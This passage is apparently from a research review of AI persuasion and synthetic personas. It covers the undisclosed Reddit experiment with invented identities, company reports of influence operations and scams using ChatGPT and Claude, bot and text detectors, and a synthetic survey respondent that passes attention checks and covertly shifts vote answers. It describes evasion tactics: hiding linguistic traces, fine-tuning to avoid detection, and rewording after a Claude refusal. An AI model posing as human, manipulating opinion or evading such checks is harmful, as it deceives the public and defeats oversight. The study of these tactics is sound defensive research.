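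The hidden arguments moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, and the open conversation moved it by 0.36. In a hypothetical vote on a payment of $1,500 a month, these shifts correspond to 1 and 21 percentage points. The 1-point estimate is compatible with no effect, since its 95% confidence interval runs from −1.6 to 3.7.

One reason for the gap is that the hidden arguments seldom reached anyone. After five weeks, only a third of the group had seen the subject come up. Velez and colleagues then added an economic news story and suggested topics to the service, but 40% still never encountered it. Among those who completed the final survey, the hidden instruction raised the share who received at least one argument for the assigned side by 51 percentage points. Dividing the effect by this share estimates the effect on people whom the arguments actually reached:

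$$\frac{0.034}{0.51} \approx 0.07$$

That is still only about a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. The arguments themselves must have been weaker, since in a typical conversation the chatbot wrote 54 words about basic income, compared with 212 in the open argument. People whose usual topics offered more openings received over twice as many hidden arguments as those with the fewest openings, but were no more persuaded. The delay before the final survey may also have mattered. The effect looked larger in people who had discussed a suitable topic within the last day, although this comparison was not randomised.

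Secrecy itself does not seem to be the main obstacle, since a hidden purpose can evidently work if it comes with a sustained conversation about the subject. In an earlier part of the experiment, Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which had a hidden instruction to present social media favourably to half of them. This shifted opinion by 0.168 standard deviations, and a shift of 0.101 remained three weeks later.

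Even in the restrained version, users whose chatbot had the hidden instruction were slightly more likely to think that it was biased and trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to keep using it. A company that pushed harder would risk losing customers, but that risk matters less to an operator with disposable accounts.

More importantly for synthetic personas, the chatbot in this trial hid its purpose, but everyone knew it was a chatbot. A synthetic persona in a political forum can argue openly and hide only that it is a machine. The small effect of the hidden arguments is therefore a poor guide to how persuasive such a persona would be, particularly on a forum where people come to argue.

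### The undisclosed experiment on Reddit

From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich posted model-written replies on the Reddit forum r/changemyview without telling anyone there. They used synthetic personas, with accounts that appeared to belong to ordinary users. People on the forum post an opinion, invite others to challenge it, and award a "delta" to any reply that changes their view.

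The researchers' draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), compares three types of reply. For generic replies, the models saw only the post. For personalised ones, they also received the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model had guessed from the poster's past activity. The third type came from a model fine-tuned on replies that had earned deltas. Personalised replies earned a delta 18% of the time, generic ones 17% and the fine-tuned model's replies 9%, compared with 3% for other users' replies.

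The accounts also invented identities. The forum's moderators listed a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a black man opposed to the Black Lives Matter movement, in an announcement reproduced in the AI Incident Database's *META* (2025). Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, used a language model to classify 1,532 of the comments after the moderators released them. The model classified 43% as claiming an identity in the first person and 65% as appealing to personal experience. Nearly all disagreed with the poster in some way, and three quarters cited outside sources such as laws or research.

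The released data can't establish that the false identities made the replies successful. They don't include which type of reply each comment was, and the researchers did not randomly assign which comments would claim an identity. The comments also contained a lot of the factual material that works well without a persona. The comparison between personalised and generic replies is imprecise too. If the three groups were about equal in size, the difference of about one percentage point is compatible with anything from a 7-point disadvantage to a 9-point advantage for personalisation.

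The comparison with human users has further problems:

- The models drafted 16 replies to each post, and another model chose the best. Human users posted whatever they happened to write.
- Human users chose which posts to answer, while the researchers assigned posts to types of reply at random. The 3% figure therefore doesn't come from a randomised comparison.
- The researchers replied to 1,061 posts but analysed only 478, because users had later deleted the others. If people were more likely to delete a post after an unconvincing exchange, or an embarrassing defeat, the rates could be too high or too low.
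- A delta is a public gesture in a community that rewards open-mindedness. It may recognise a good point on a detail, and it doesn't show whether the poster still held the new view a week later.

The draft partly answers the first of these by reporting that the personalised replies had a higher success rate than 98% of the forum's expert users. The replies were therefore probably good by the forum's standards, but the size of their advantage remains doubtful.

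The people on the forum had not consented, and its rules banned undisclosed AI content. The researchers argued that disclosure would have made the study impossible and that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the rules. They had checked every comment for harmful content before posting. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist, called the study "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen" on social media, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). The university formally warned the lead researcher but initially defended the value of the results. Reddit responded with legal demands, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*, and the researchers eventually abandoned the study.

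According to the moderators, the ethics commission had approved "values based arguments". The researchers then switched to personalised and fine-tuned arguments without asking the commission again. The original plan might have produced evidence on value matching, though without the consent of the forum's users.

### How to test a value-consistent persona

None of these experiments varied whether a speaker's values fit together. A test of that would need to keep the arguments identical, as *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) does. Its participants talk to an AI assistant and then decide whether to accept a budget for a fictional project. The assistant gives everyone the same arguments, varying only its warmth and how it relates its answers to the participant's background.

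For a persona, the conversation could begin with everyday dilemmas that reveal its priorities, and then move to a fixed argument on an unrelated issue. The four pairings of values suggested for the trial of trust would work here too, with opinion change as the outcome. Researchers could then calculate the benefit of consistency separately for readers who share the persona's main value and readers who hold the opposite one:

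$$F = \Delta_{\text{consistent}} - \Delta_{\text{contradictory}}$$

Here $\Delta$ is the average change of opinion. If only the persona's similarity to the reader mattered, a consistently kind persona would persuade kind readers more than a contradictory one would, and power-seeking readers less. $F$ might then be 2 points among kind readers and −2 among power-seeking readers. If $F$ were positive in both groups, consistency itself would be making the persona more persuasive.

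The trial should also include a version in which an openly artificial assistant makes the same argument, because pretending to be human may not help. Stanford Graduate School of Business' *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?* describes experiments in which people were more receptive to an opposing political message when they believed it came from AI rather than another person. If a persona persuaded people better than a contradictory persona but worse than the openly artificial assistant, a propagandist who could run the assistant instead would have little use for the persona.

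The size of the trial depends on how small an effect would matter. If individual changes of opinion have a standard deviation of 15 points, an 80% chance of detecting a difference of $\delta$ points requires about this many people in each group:

$$n \approx 2\left(\frac{2.8 \times 15}{\delta}\right)^2$$

A trial would need about 900 people per group to detect a 2-point benefit, which is a little less than the benefit of telling a model to use facts. It would need about 19,000 to detect an effect as small as that of personalisation. An operator would hardly notice a benefit that small in any one conversation.

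A persona might also help by getting people to listen in the first place, which trials would miss if they only included people who had already agreed to listen. The hidden arguments about basic income failed partly because the subject so rarely came up. A likeable character with a steady outlook might gain followers, get invited into private groups, or keep a stranger talking long enough to hear the argument. Researchers could measure this by letting participants choose whether to continue the conversation, and comparing how many reach the argument with and without the persona.

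## Reports of real influence operations and scams

A persona that persuades volunteers in a trial may still fail in a real operation, where the targets haven't agreed to listen. Most public evidence on how operators use language models comes from the companies that sell access to the models. When OpenAI or Anthropic finds customers running a covert campaign, it bans the accounts and sometimes publishes a case report.

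Both companies rate a campaign's reach on the Breakout Scale, a six-category measure from the Brookings Institution, an American think tank. According to Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops*, category 1 content stays within a single community or platform, while category 6 content has provoked a policy response or other concrete action, such as violence. None of the five campaigns in OpenAI's first report on influence operations, in 2024, scored above 2. The scale does not measure how many people believe the content.

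In October 2026, OpenAI rated a Russian campaign 5 and an Iranian one 4. They were the first it considered high-impact, as Johnson reported in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (2026).

### A research centre with unwitting staff

OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* describes a Russian campaign called Dark Clark, named after an invented persona, Mia Clark. The operators presented Clark as the head of the Social Research Center, which claimed to study the Indian diaspora in Latin America and India's relations with the region. They mainly aimed to damage Ukraine's reputation in Latin America.

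The persona needed little depth because the operators recruited researchers in Latin America, who interviewed experts and wrote reports, apparently without knowing that they were working for Russians. Antoniuk reported in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026) that these employees, not ChatGPT, produced much of what the centre published.

According to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), the operators used ChatGPT mainly to write reports to their superiors. Some of these discussed wages, hiring and firing, which convinced OpenAI that the Russians probably controlled the centre rather than just observing it. The operators also used ChatGPT to write fake leaked documents and scripts for fake recordings. In one recording, an employee of Bolivia's state water company seemed to announce that the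 government was about to cut off water to La Paz. The government had to issue a denial.

A hoax in Peru reached further than any other campaign OpenAI had seen, because it drew a public response from a politician. The operators reported that they had posed as a regional education authority and persuaded schools to hold activities about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a nationalist leader whose movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. A Peruvian outlet confirmed that one such event took place. After a Polish news report about it, a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament suggested banning Bandera's admirers from entering the country, although the politician may already have been inclined to take that position.

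The operators' memos are good evidence of what they were trying to do but poor evidence that they succeeded, because OpenAI found that the operators took credit for events they had not caused.

The model may also have added little. In 2020, before chatbots could help, Russian propagandists ran a similar operation that posed as an independent news outlet. OpenAI concluded that both October campaigns closely resembled complex operations from before AI, and that AI had made some of the work easier.

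### False journalists and borrowed experts

The Iranian campaign depended more on the model's writing. Its operators invented seven journalists and placed nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets between July 2025 and October 2026. Most of the articles were about the war between the United States and Iran. Each journalist averaged about one article a month, a normal rate for a freelance writer. The operators used ChatGPT to polish the articles and write pitches to editors. OpenAI thought the operators were probably a commercial firm working for a client, but could not identify them.

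A false author has to satisfy an editor, who sees a pitch and a finished text and may never speak to the writer. Darren Linvill, who studies online influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that a few years ago an Iranian operation would have struggled much more to write English that legitimate outlets would publish. Middle East Monitor, a British site, published at least 21 articles by four of the false authors. But one of the false authors posted in the community section of the American site Daily Kos, where anyone can publish without prior review.

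The reach of these articles is hard to judge. One outlet had nearly 2 million Facebook followers, but the articles often drew few comments or reactions. The operators also used ChatGPT to write batches of social media comments in English and Persian, and these attracted little attention.

OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (August 2026) describes a fake think tank, the International Burke Institute. The institute claimed to be based in Israel and published an index of national sovereignty that made Russia look good. Its website listed famous scholars, including Francis Fukuyama and Noam Chomsky. Jessica Brandt of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, found at least three of the Council's current and former experts on the list. She wrote in *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations* that none of them had heard of the institute.

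People seem to have built most of the website without ChatGPT. OpenAI checked 36 articles attributed to the institute's experts and found that 34 were copies of work published elsewhere. One article on migration carried the name and photograph of an Australian professor of food science. Another text called Germany's former governing parties "the Svetofor coalition". Germans call them the traffic-light coalition, and *svetofor* is Russian for traffic light, so the author had probably machine-translated a Russian text.

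ChatGPT wrote social media posts promoting the articles, replies to Substack users, and German posts for a Telegram channel critical of Ukraine and the German government. The operators told it to hide any linguistic signs that they were Russian. These posts were OpenAI's first lead, and following them exposed the rest of the campaign. Meta, which had received information from OpenAI, found related activity on Facebook and Instagram. It reported that the operators had also tried to place fabricated papers by fictitious authors on academic websites.

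Most posts had few views, though the campaign's Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. OpenAI put the campaign at the lower end of category 3, meaning it used several platforms and showed some signs of reaching real audiences. The institute disputed press coverage of the findings. A few real people in Israel may have represented the institute at conferences, but OpenAI could not determine how they were connected to the Russian operators.

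In all three cases, credibility came mainly from institutions: a research centre with employees, outlets with editors, and a list of distinguished names. None of these required a character with a coherent set of values.

### What the operators told their personas

Some persona instructions in Anthropic's cases include political profiles. In 2025, the company exposed a commercial service that used Claude to run more than 100 personas on Facebook and X. According to Candid.Technology's *Anthropic’s Claude AI exploited to for hundreds of fake political personas*, the personas engaged with thousands of real accounts and took political positions that supported or undermined European, Iranian, Kenyan and Emirati interests, depending on the client. The service ran at least four campaigns. It kept and updated a record of each persona's attributes, and personas responded with humour when users accused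 them of being bots. Claude also made tactical choices, such as when a persona should comment on or share a post.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes nine more influence operations, five of which show how varied the instructions can be.

| Operation | Voices it presented | What guided them | Breakout category |
|---|---|---|---|
| French advertising agency | Invented reporters on about 70 false news sites | A political slant to suit each site's audience | 2 |
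| Iranian state institutions | Foreign writers and ordinary citizens | Manuals based on an official doctrine of propaganda as a religious duty | 3 |
| Iranian opposition group in exile | A real activist, and AI-generated "average Iranians" | The group's founding doctrine, and the activist's own posts | 2 |
| Kenyan marketer | Ordinary Kenyans on X | Supplied talking points, and an instruction to sound spontaneous | 1 |
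| Operator linked to the government of the United Arab Emirates | About 300 supposedly independent influencers | A standing mission to dismantle the Muslim Brotherhood | 3 |

Judging by the published descriptions, none of these operators used a value prompt. They specified opinions, objectives and styles instead. That is probably enough for a campaign with fixed messages. The Kenyan marketer decided on the political content before using Claude, and used the same template to advertise shops.

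The French agency is the clearest example of displayed values differing from an operator's purpose. It had Claude rewrite the same news story with opposite ideological slants for different audiences, and Anthropic concluded that the agency's politics changed depending on who was paying it.

Other operators used demographic identities. OpenAI's *“Data Center Bandwagon” Campaign* (2026) describes users, probably in China, who posed as Americans from various backgrounds to criticise American data centres. Some posed as Chinese immigrants in the United States. Experiments suggest that a model given such an identity will exaggerate the group's values, but these case reports don't assess whether readers noticed any exaggeration.

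The Iranian opposition group used the most personal method. It instructed Claude to read roughly 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist and copy the activist's style. Claude then held live political conversations with the activist's contacts and sent more than 30 of them an invented news headline. This resembles the experiment in which models inferred a person's values from a completed questionnaire, because the posts presumably conveyed the activist's priorities without anyone naming them.

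To Anthropic's knowledge, the contacts did not realise that they were talking to an AI-assisted account, but Anthropic had no way to ask them what they had suspected. Acquaintances in the small trial could usually tell a person's real replies from a model's imitation, perhaps because they could compare the two. The contacts saw only the imitation, on an account that they had reason to trust.

### Dating services and false lawyers

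A persona has more to do in a scam, because the victim has to keep talking to it. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) includes a case called Operation Date Bait. According to Digital Watch's *AI misuse in online scams involving OpenAI models*, the scammers used chatbots to promote a fictitious dating service to young men in Indonesia. It is one of a group of romance and "task" scams in which model-written messages build an emotional connection before the scammers ask for money. In a typical task scam, the victim does small online jobs and then has to pay to continue or to collect the supposed earnings.

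The order of events in Date Bait closely matches what Gressel and colleagues heard from scam workers, which supports their expectation that criminals would use models to build trust. Date Bait doesn't show that a model builds trust better than a person does, or that the persona's values made any difference.

Scammers can also gain trust without warmth. In Operation False Witness, described in the same report, they posed as lawyers and charged advance fees for recovery services that did not exist. Such schemes usually target people who have already lost money to fraud. A fake lawyer has to seem competent and official, which a fluent model can probably manage without much of a personality.

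The Breakout Scale is of little use for scams, because a scam with only ten victims may have made a lot of money, while a propaganda post with only ten readers has failed. An AI company sees the messages that a scammer drafts with its model but not the payment, which goes through a bank or a cryptocurrency exchange. Case reports are therefore better evidence of how scammers use models than of how much the models add to victims' losses.

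### Reach, and whether anyone changed their mind

Anthropic found that most of the content from its nine influence cases drew little or no authentic engagement. The French agency's network published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages and barely reached anyone outside its own accounts. State media were the most successful at reaching people. A Russian-speaking operator in the Central African Republic used Claude to prepare stories that a local radio station broadcast daily, and this campaign reached category 4. OpenAI's comparison of its October campaigns similarly found that placing stories in established media reached more people than running false social media accounts. Digital Watch reports that engagement in the February cases also depended largely on the size of the accounts.

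These results suggest that an operator gains more from a good channel than from a convincing character. In October 2026, Renée DiResta, a propaganda researcher at Georgetown University, argued in *Production, Persuasion, and Power* that generative AI can increase both the quantity and the quality of foreign influence campaigns, but that it remains uncertain whether the campaigns influence public opinion.

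The uncertainty exists partly because companies count views, reposts and official denials, which do not measure belief. Still, a large effect is unlikely when reach is small. One of the Russian state-media posts that Anthropic matched to Claude's output had about 2,000 views. In the trial by Velez and colleagues, eight weeks of hidden arguments shifted support for a policy by about 1 percentage point. If the post had the same effect and every view came from a different person, about 20 people would have changed sides.

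Measuring a campaign's effect would require surveys of people who saw it and of similar people who did not, ideally from before it started. That is difficult to arrange for a secret campaign. A campaign can also do harm without changing opinion. Peruvian schools held an event under false pretences, and the Bolivian government had to calm people about their water supply. The Iranian opposition group compiled psychological dossiers on dozens of people inside Iran, where a leak could put them in danger.

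### The forecast of AI swarms

Researchers writing in *Science* in 2026 forecast a more capable kind of campaign, the AI swarm, in which one operator directs many model-driven personas with lasting identities and memories. The personas coordinate with one another, adjust to people's reactions, and join online communities to create a false impression of widespread agreement. The researchers treat domestic politicians and parties, along with foreign governments, as major sources of manipulation, which fits the cases from Kenya and Bangladesh.

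Several of the components already exist. A Turkish technology company used Claude to build an election platform for Malaysia with about a thousand fake accounts on X. The Iranian opposition group gave several workers access to a shared AI agent, a program that could keep producing content from stored instructions without a person directing each session. In Bangladesh, one person ran an automated system that requested false news from Claude in fixed batches and scheduled the resulting videos weeks ahead.

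None of these amounted to a swarm. The Bangladeshi system produced the same number of stories whatever the audience did. A committee approved the Iranian group's content. The Malaysian accounts could make a politician's posts look popular by inflating view counts, which requires no conversation. The commercial service from 2025 was closer in one respect, because Claude decided how individual personas should react to other users' posts. But there is no report of personas that planned together, learned what worked and won over a real community.

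This may change quickly, since operators already have the tools and mostly need to combine them. None of Anthropic's influence cases involved its strongest models, so they are also a poor guide to what the best models of late 2026 could do. Value prompts would be more useful in a swarm than in the campaigns reported so far, because a persona that spends months in a community has to give opinions on subjects its operator never anticipated. A stated set of values could keep those opinions consistent.

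### How operators got caught

Many of the exposed operators gave themselves away by using the model for paperwork. Linvill said that the Russians behind Dark Clark had used AI as a shortcut, "but in this case it helped get them caught". In 2025, Chinese operators had ChatGPT write a performance review that described how they had set up their operation. Their behaviour on social media closely matched it, according to KPBS (2025). OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes how the users behind the campaign against data centres also asked ChatGPT to edit work reports that revealed their security concerns.

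Seeing the prompts can also help investigators link activities that look unrelated from outside. A Chinese campaign that OpenAI exposed in February 2025 posted short comments on X and placed long articles on Latin American news sites. According to Axios' *OpenAI finds new Chinese influence campaigns using its tools* (2025), Ben Nimmo, OpenAI's principal investigator, said the company could not have linked the two without seeing how the operators used AI.

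Anthropic found the radio operation after a tip from All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates Russian mercenaries. It found the Kenyan operation after a tip from OpenAI about users who had returned to its platform after a ban. The French agency's network attracted attention when its sites published nearly identical articles within three minutes of each other.

These methods are more likely to catch careless operators. Someone who writes memos by hand, or never tells the model what a friendly conversation is for, leaves a company much less to find. A swarm run by one person could leave even less evidence, because that person has no superiors to report to. But a large automated system needs written instructions, which a company can see if the system uses its models.

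### What the companies can't see

Each company sees only its own users, and operators switch between services. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) links an influence operation that Anthropic exposed in 2025 to an actor that OpenAI had already banned in 2024, a connection OpenAI could make only because Anthropic had published details. The same report describes Chinese-speaking users working on phishing and malware who asked ChatGPT how to automate more of the work with DeepSeek, a Chinese model. Brandt argues that AI companies should publish such reports routinely, as social media companies have learned to do.

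The published cases are also a selective sample. Anthropic describes the cases in its September report as the most notable and novel it has found, not as typical misuse. It chose its 2025 cases because they clearly illustrated emerging trends, according to Security Boulevard's *Anthropic Outlines How Bad Actors Abuse Its Claude AI Models* (2025). When OpenAI's first report found only weak campaigns, Josh Goldstein of Georgetown University warned in GZERO Media's *Generative influence* that people "should not over-index" on it. The stronger campaigns of October 2026 support his warning.

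This matters for the apparent absence of value prompts. Suppose that a share $u$ of operations use them, and that a case report mentions the fact with probability $m$ when it is true. If the cases are independent, the chance that none of $n$ reports mentions a value prompt is

$$P(\text{no mention}) = (1 - um)^n$$

OpenAI and Anthropic mentioned no value prompts in their accounts of 13 operations, which are the first four campaigns described above and the nine in Anthropic's September report. If half of all operations used value prompts and companies always mentioned them, the chance of finding no mention would be about 1 in 8,000. But companies seldom publish full prompts, partly because doing so could help imitators. If half of operations still used value prompts but companies mentioned them only a fifth of the time, the chance would be about 1 in 4. The lack of mentions is therefore only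 weak evidence that operators don't use value prompts.

The formula covers only operators whom a company could have observed. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on a private computer, where the developer can't see how it is used. Claude refused to name real people as militants for the radio operation in the Central African Republic, and the operator switched to quoting anonymous sources. A private model without safeguards wouldn't refuse such a request, and nobody outside would see it.

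The little public information about such systems comes from other kinds of evidence. Leaked documents covered in Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025) suggest that GoLaxy, a Chinese technology company, used generative AI for influence operations in Taiwan and Hong Kong. According to a Lawfare podcast, its system collects millions of data points a day, builds psychological profiles and generates personas. An opinion article in The Salt Lake Tribune (2025) links the company's public platform to DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model. Psychological profiles could well include values, so GoLaxy's system may be closer to the method that Yehudai and colleagues warned about than anything in the American companies' reports. The leaked documents reveal more about the system's design than about its results.

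Investigators can also start from the accounts themselves. Citizen Lab (2025), a research group at the University of Toronto, studied an AI-assisted network that promoted regime change in Iran and timed its posts to Israeli airstrikes on a Tehran prison. Linvill's team had first noticed 37 accounts on X that posted during the same hours of the day using the same software. Investigators can look for such clues whichever model the operators use.

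## Tests of detectors on texts, accounts and survey answers

Software can search for such clues in far more accounts than human investigators can check, and researchers have built detectors for single posts, whole accounts and survey answers. Yehudai and colleagues asked for ways to detect personas created by value prompts, but no detector built for this purpose seems to have appeared since June 2025 on arXiv, where much language model research first appears. A company could have an unpublished one.

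The existing tests used cryptocurrency bots, simulated users, imitations of real people, and survey respondents with invented demographics, rather than value-steered personas. They can still show which clues a value prompt would probably leave intact. How well the results apply to value-steered personas also depends on whether the detector had already seen text from the same model. A high detection rate means little if the detector also flags many real people.

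### From single posts to networks of accounts

Some detectors judge a single text without any training examples. They rely on the tendency of language models to pick words that they rate as likely, while people more often choose surprising ones. GLTR, a tool of this kind, has a language model predict each word from the words before it and records how high the actual word ranks among the predictions. Fast-DetectGPT compares the text with alternatives that a model would have produced at the same positions:

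$$z = \frac{\log p(x) - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Here $\log p(x)$ measures how likely the text is, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are its mean and standard deviation across the alternatives. A high $z$ suggests that a machine wrote the text.

The detector doesn't have access to the persona's prompt, though. A sentence about duty to one's ancestors may be very likely for a model given a value prompt about tradition, but a detector without that prompt may assign it a low probability and therefore classify it as human-written.

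Other text detectors learn from labelled examples. A program converts each text into numbers, such as how often it contains each word, and a classifier learns which combinations distinguish machine-written text from human writing. These detectors can work very well on text from the models that wrote the examples, but they may fail on text from other models.

A detector can also combine evidence from an account's whole history. Suppose machine-written posts score half a standard deviation higher than human ones on average. A cutoff halfway between the two averages would wrongly flag 40% of human posts. Averaging 25 posts reduces the random variation by a factor of five, so the same cutoff would wrongly flag only 11% of human accounts. But this assumes that everyone's posts vary around the same average. If someone naturally writes in a formal, conventional way, a detector could wrongly flag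 them with more confidence as they post more.

Detectors can use behaviour that doesn't depend on wording, such as how often an account posts, at what hours, and in what order it writes, reposts and replies. Links between accounts can also expose coordination. A graph neural network can use these links by describing each account by its own features and then repeatedly mixing in the features of the accounts connected to it, so an account surrounded by known bots looks suspicious. This is promising against an operator with hundreds of public personas, but less useful against the caring friend persona, whose operator may use each account to write privately to a single victim.

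*Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* (Xiong, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reviews 215 papers from 2019 to 2024. Some of these papers reported detection accuracy above 98%, while others found that up to 29.6% of bots enhanced with language models escaped detection. Both findings may be accurate, because a detector's accuracy depends heavily on the accounts used to test it.

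### TRACE-Bot

A detector from 2026 shows how much the choice of accounts can matter. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE-Bot*, set out to detect social media accounts run by language models. Their system works in four steps:

1. It collects profile information, including the account's name, biography, creation date, follower count, verification status and privacy settings.
2. It writes the account's actions as a string of letters, with O for an original post, R for a repost and P for a reply, and measures how well the string compresses.
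3. It runs GLTR and Fast-DetectGPT on every post, then calculates the average, spread, highest and lowest scores for the account, and the share of posts above a cutoff.
4. GPT-2, an early language model, converts the profile text into numbers. A small neural network processes the numerical information, and a final classifier combines the two.

Compression is a simple way to measure repetition. The zlib program, which Wang and colleagues used, replaces a repeated stretch with a short reference to its earlier occurrence. The compression ratio is

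$$r = \frac{\text{compressed size}}{\text{original size}}$$

A string of 200 actions that alternates between posts and replies shrinks to about 12 characters, a ratio of 0.06. If the three actions were equally common and randomly ordered, no program could shrink 200-action strings below about 40 characters on average, a ratio of 0.2. Wang and colleagues write that repetitive accounts tend to have higher ratios, but by their definition the ratios should be lower. This error shouldn't affect the detector, because it learns from the data whether higher or lower ratios are suspicious.

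The measure has limitations. A person who only reposts other people's messages produces a very repetitive string. The letters record order but not time, so an account that posts at exactly noon every day looks the same as one that posts the same things at irregular hours. A value prompt would not change the string much, unless the model also controlled when the account posted and replied.

Wang and colleagues tested the detector on two datasets. Fox8-23 contains 1,140 accounts that posted model-written text on Twitter and 1,140 real users. BotSim-24 contains 1,906 bots from a simulated social network and 1,000 real users. For each dataset, the researchers trained the detector on one part and tested it on another.

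The detector correctly classified 98.5% of the accounts in Fox8-23 and 97.5% of those in BotSim-24. The reported scores imply that it wrongly flagged 4 of 228 real users (1.8%) in Fox8-23 and 9 of 200 (4.5%) in BotSim-24. The best of the 11 older detectors was almost as accurate, at 98.0% and 97.0%. BotRuler, another older detector, caught 99.9% of the bots in both datasets but correctly classified only half of the accounts in BotSim-24, because it flagged nearly all of them.

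When the researchers removed parts of the input, the results were less flattering to their design:

| Information available to the detector | Accuracy on Fox8-23 | Accuracy on BotSim-24 |
|---|---|---|
| Profile, actions and posts | 98.5% | 97.5% |
| Profile only | 98.5% | 99.0% |
| Actions and posts | 92.8% | 78.3% |
| Posts only | 82.2% | 79.5% |
| Actions only | 88.2% | 55.0% |

The profile alone did as well as the full system on one dataset and better on the other. Wang and colleagues conclude that reliable detection requires all three kinds of information, but these results don't support that.

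The profiles may be so informative because of how the datasets were built. The real users in Fox8-23 come from older collections, some dating from 2017 to 2019, while the bots are more recent. A detector given creation dates and follower counts could learn to recognise which collection an account came from. The bots may also have been easy to spot. The example that the researchers discuss is an account called BTC Hope, whose biography is full of cryptocurrency hashtags.

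A profile is weak evidence against an operator who uses a real person's account, as the Iranian opposition group did with its activist. The detector would then have to rely on posts and actions, and using only those, it misjudged about a fifth of the accounts in BotSim-24. The error rate may be higher for a new model, because Wang and colleagues did not train the system on one dataset and test it on the other. They acknowledge that it may not transfer to other platforms or languages.

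The false positive rate also depends on the ratio of bots to real users in the training data. When the Fox8-23 training data contained three bots for every real user, the detector still caught over 99% of the bots, but only 83% of the accounts it flagged were bots. If the test set still had equal numbers of bots and real users, the detector must have flagged about a fifth of the real users.

In *Generalizable Social Bot Detection via Multi-Granularity Summarization and Domain-Invariant Learning*, Qiao, Tang and colleagues (2026) address the detection of bots among unfamiliar accounts. They trained a detector on 13 datasets and tested it on two collected later. During training, one part of the system predicts which dataset an account came from, while the rest learns to describe accounts so that this prediction fails. Ideally, the remaining information separates bots from people in every dataset.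 They report consistent improvements over competing methods.

This test is closer to the problem platforms face, since new bots always appear after the training data was collected. The system also has a language model summarise each account's posts by theme, sentiment, emotion, style and purpose. The summaries don't cover values, but someone could add them in the same way.

### What prompted replies still get wrong

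TRACE-Bot's results make it hard to separate the quality of the writing from everything else about an account. Münker, Schwager and colleagues (2026) compared the writing alone in *Next Reply Prediction X Dataset*, using German and English political discussions on X from the first half of 2023. For each of 1,000 test users per language, they showed the model Qwen3 8B three posts with the user's replies and asked it to reply to a fourth post in keeping with the user's earlier style and views. They also fine-tuned a version for each language on 5,000 examples from other users.

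The prompted replies differed from the real ones in several ways:

- They contained a different pattern of conjunctions, such as "and" or "because", which the researchers take as a sign of more complex sentences.
- They were more often positive in emotion.
- They covered a wider range of topics.

A classifier then labelled each reply as written by a person, the prompted model or the fine-tuned model. With the best combination of features, its F1 score for prompted replies was 0.83 in German and 0.80 in English. With word frequencies alone, it scored 0.83 and 0.78, so fairly superficial differences in vocabulary were enough to identify most of these replies.

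Fine-tuned replies were much harder to identify, with F1 scores of 0.69 in German and 0.64 in English. The scores for human replies were about as low, at 0.67 and 0.65, so the classifier must often have mistaken human replies for generated ones, generated ones for human, or both. Münker and colleagues don't report a false positive rate. Their results suggest that an operator who only prompts a model is more likely to be detected than one who fine-tunes it, whereas the experiments on harmful values suggested that fine-tuning gives an operator little advantage. Both can be true, because a prompt may be enough to give a persona the right values without making its replies on X believable.

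The classifier learned from replies by the same small model that wrote the test replies, which made its task easier. The researchers also kept every reply regardless of length or formatting, so a slightly more careful operator might remove some of the differences. Larger models may leave different traces.

The personas had no explicit value prompt, but the earlier replies would have reflected some of each user's values. A value prompt could make the traces stronger or weaker, though nobody seems to have tested this. A benevolent persona might sound even more positive than the default, while one prompted to value power might sound less positive and closer to the tone of a political argument on X.

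### A survey respondent with a memory

Online surveys are a clear test of persona detection, because every respondent answers the same questions and researchers can add questions designed to catch machines. They are also a target for disinformation, since false answers can make a policy or candidate look more popular than it is.

Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built a synthetic respondent to test whether the usual checks would stop it. For each survey, the program drew a random profile of age, gender, race, education, income, home state and political party, and gave it to the language model with all earlier questions and answers. In most experiments the model was OpenAI's o4-mini, and the program used the same prompt of about 500 words for every question.

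The memory kept the answers consistent with one another. Reported rent rose with income, from an average of $591 a month in the lowest bracket to $2,154 in the highest. An 88-year-old persona said it had three children but spent no time at children's sports events, because its children had grown up. Spelling mistakes were more than three times as common among personas with the least education as among those with a college degree.

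The respondent passed 99.8% of 6,000 attention checks, such as instructions to select a particular answer. As *How online studies must increase their defences against AI* explains, researchers designed these checks to catch careless people, and language models follow instructions well.

Westwood also tried "reverse shibboleths", tasks that are easy for a model but hard for most people, such as quoting the US Constitution exactly. The respondent declined 97.7% of them. It hid its general knowledge less well, naming 75% of US state capitals correctly, which Westwood considers unrealistically high.

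On a questionnaire about the desire for chaos, the personas almost always gave the lowest ratings and never agreed with two of the items. Yehudai and colleagues cite earlier work that found a similar bias towards prosocial values even when researchers told models to behave otherwise. Surveys might use such items to detect language models, but Westwood reports that a simple change to the prompt removed this bias, and many real people would also reject every item.

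The respondent could also favour a party covertly. When Westwood told it to favour the Republican Party but report its own party truthfully, the share of personas that identified as Republican hardly changed, but the share that said they would vote for the Republican candidate for president in 2028 rose from 38% to 97%. Westwood calculated that between 10 and 52 such respondents, if they got into the polls, could have reversed the leader in each of seven national polls before the 2024 election.

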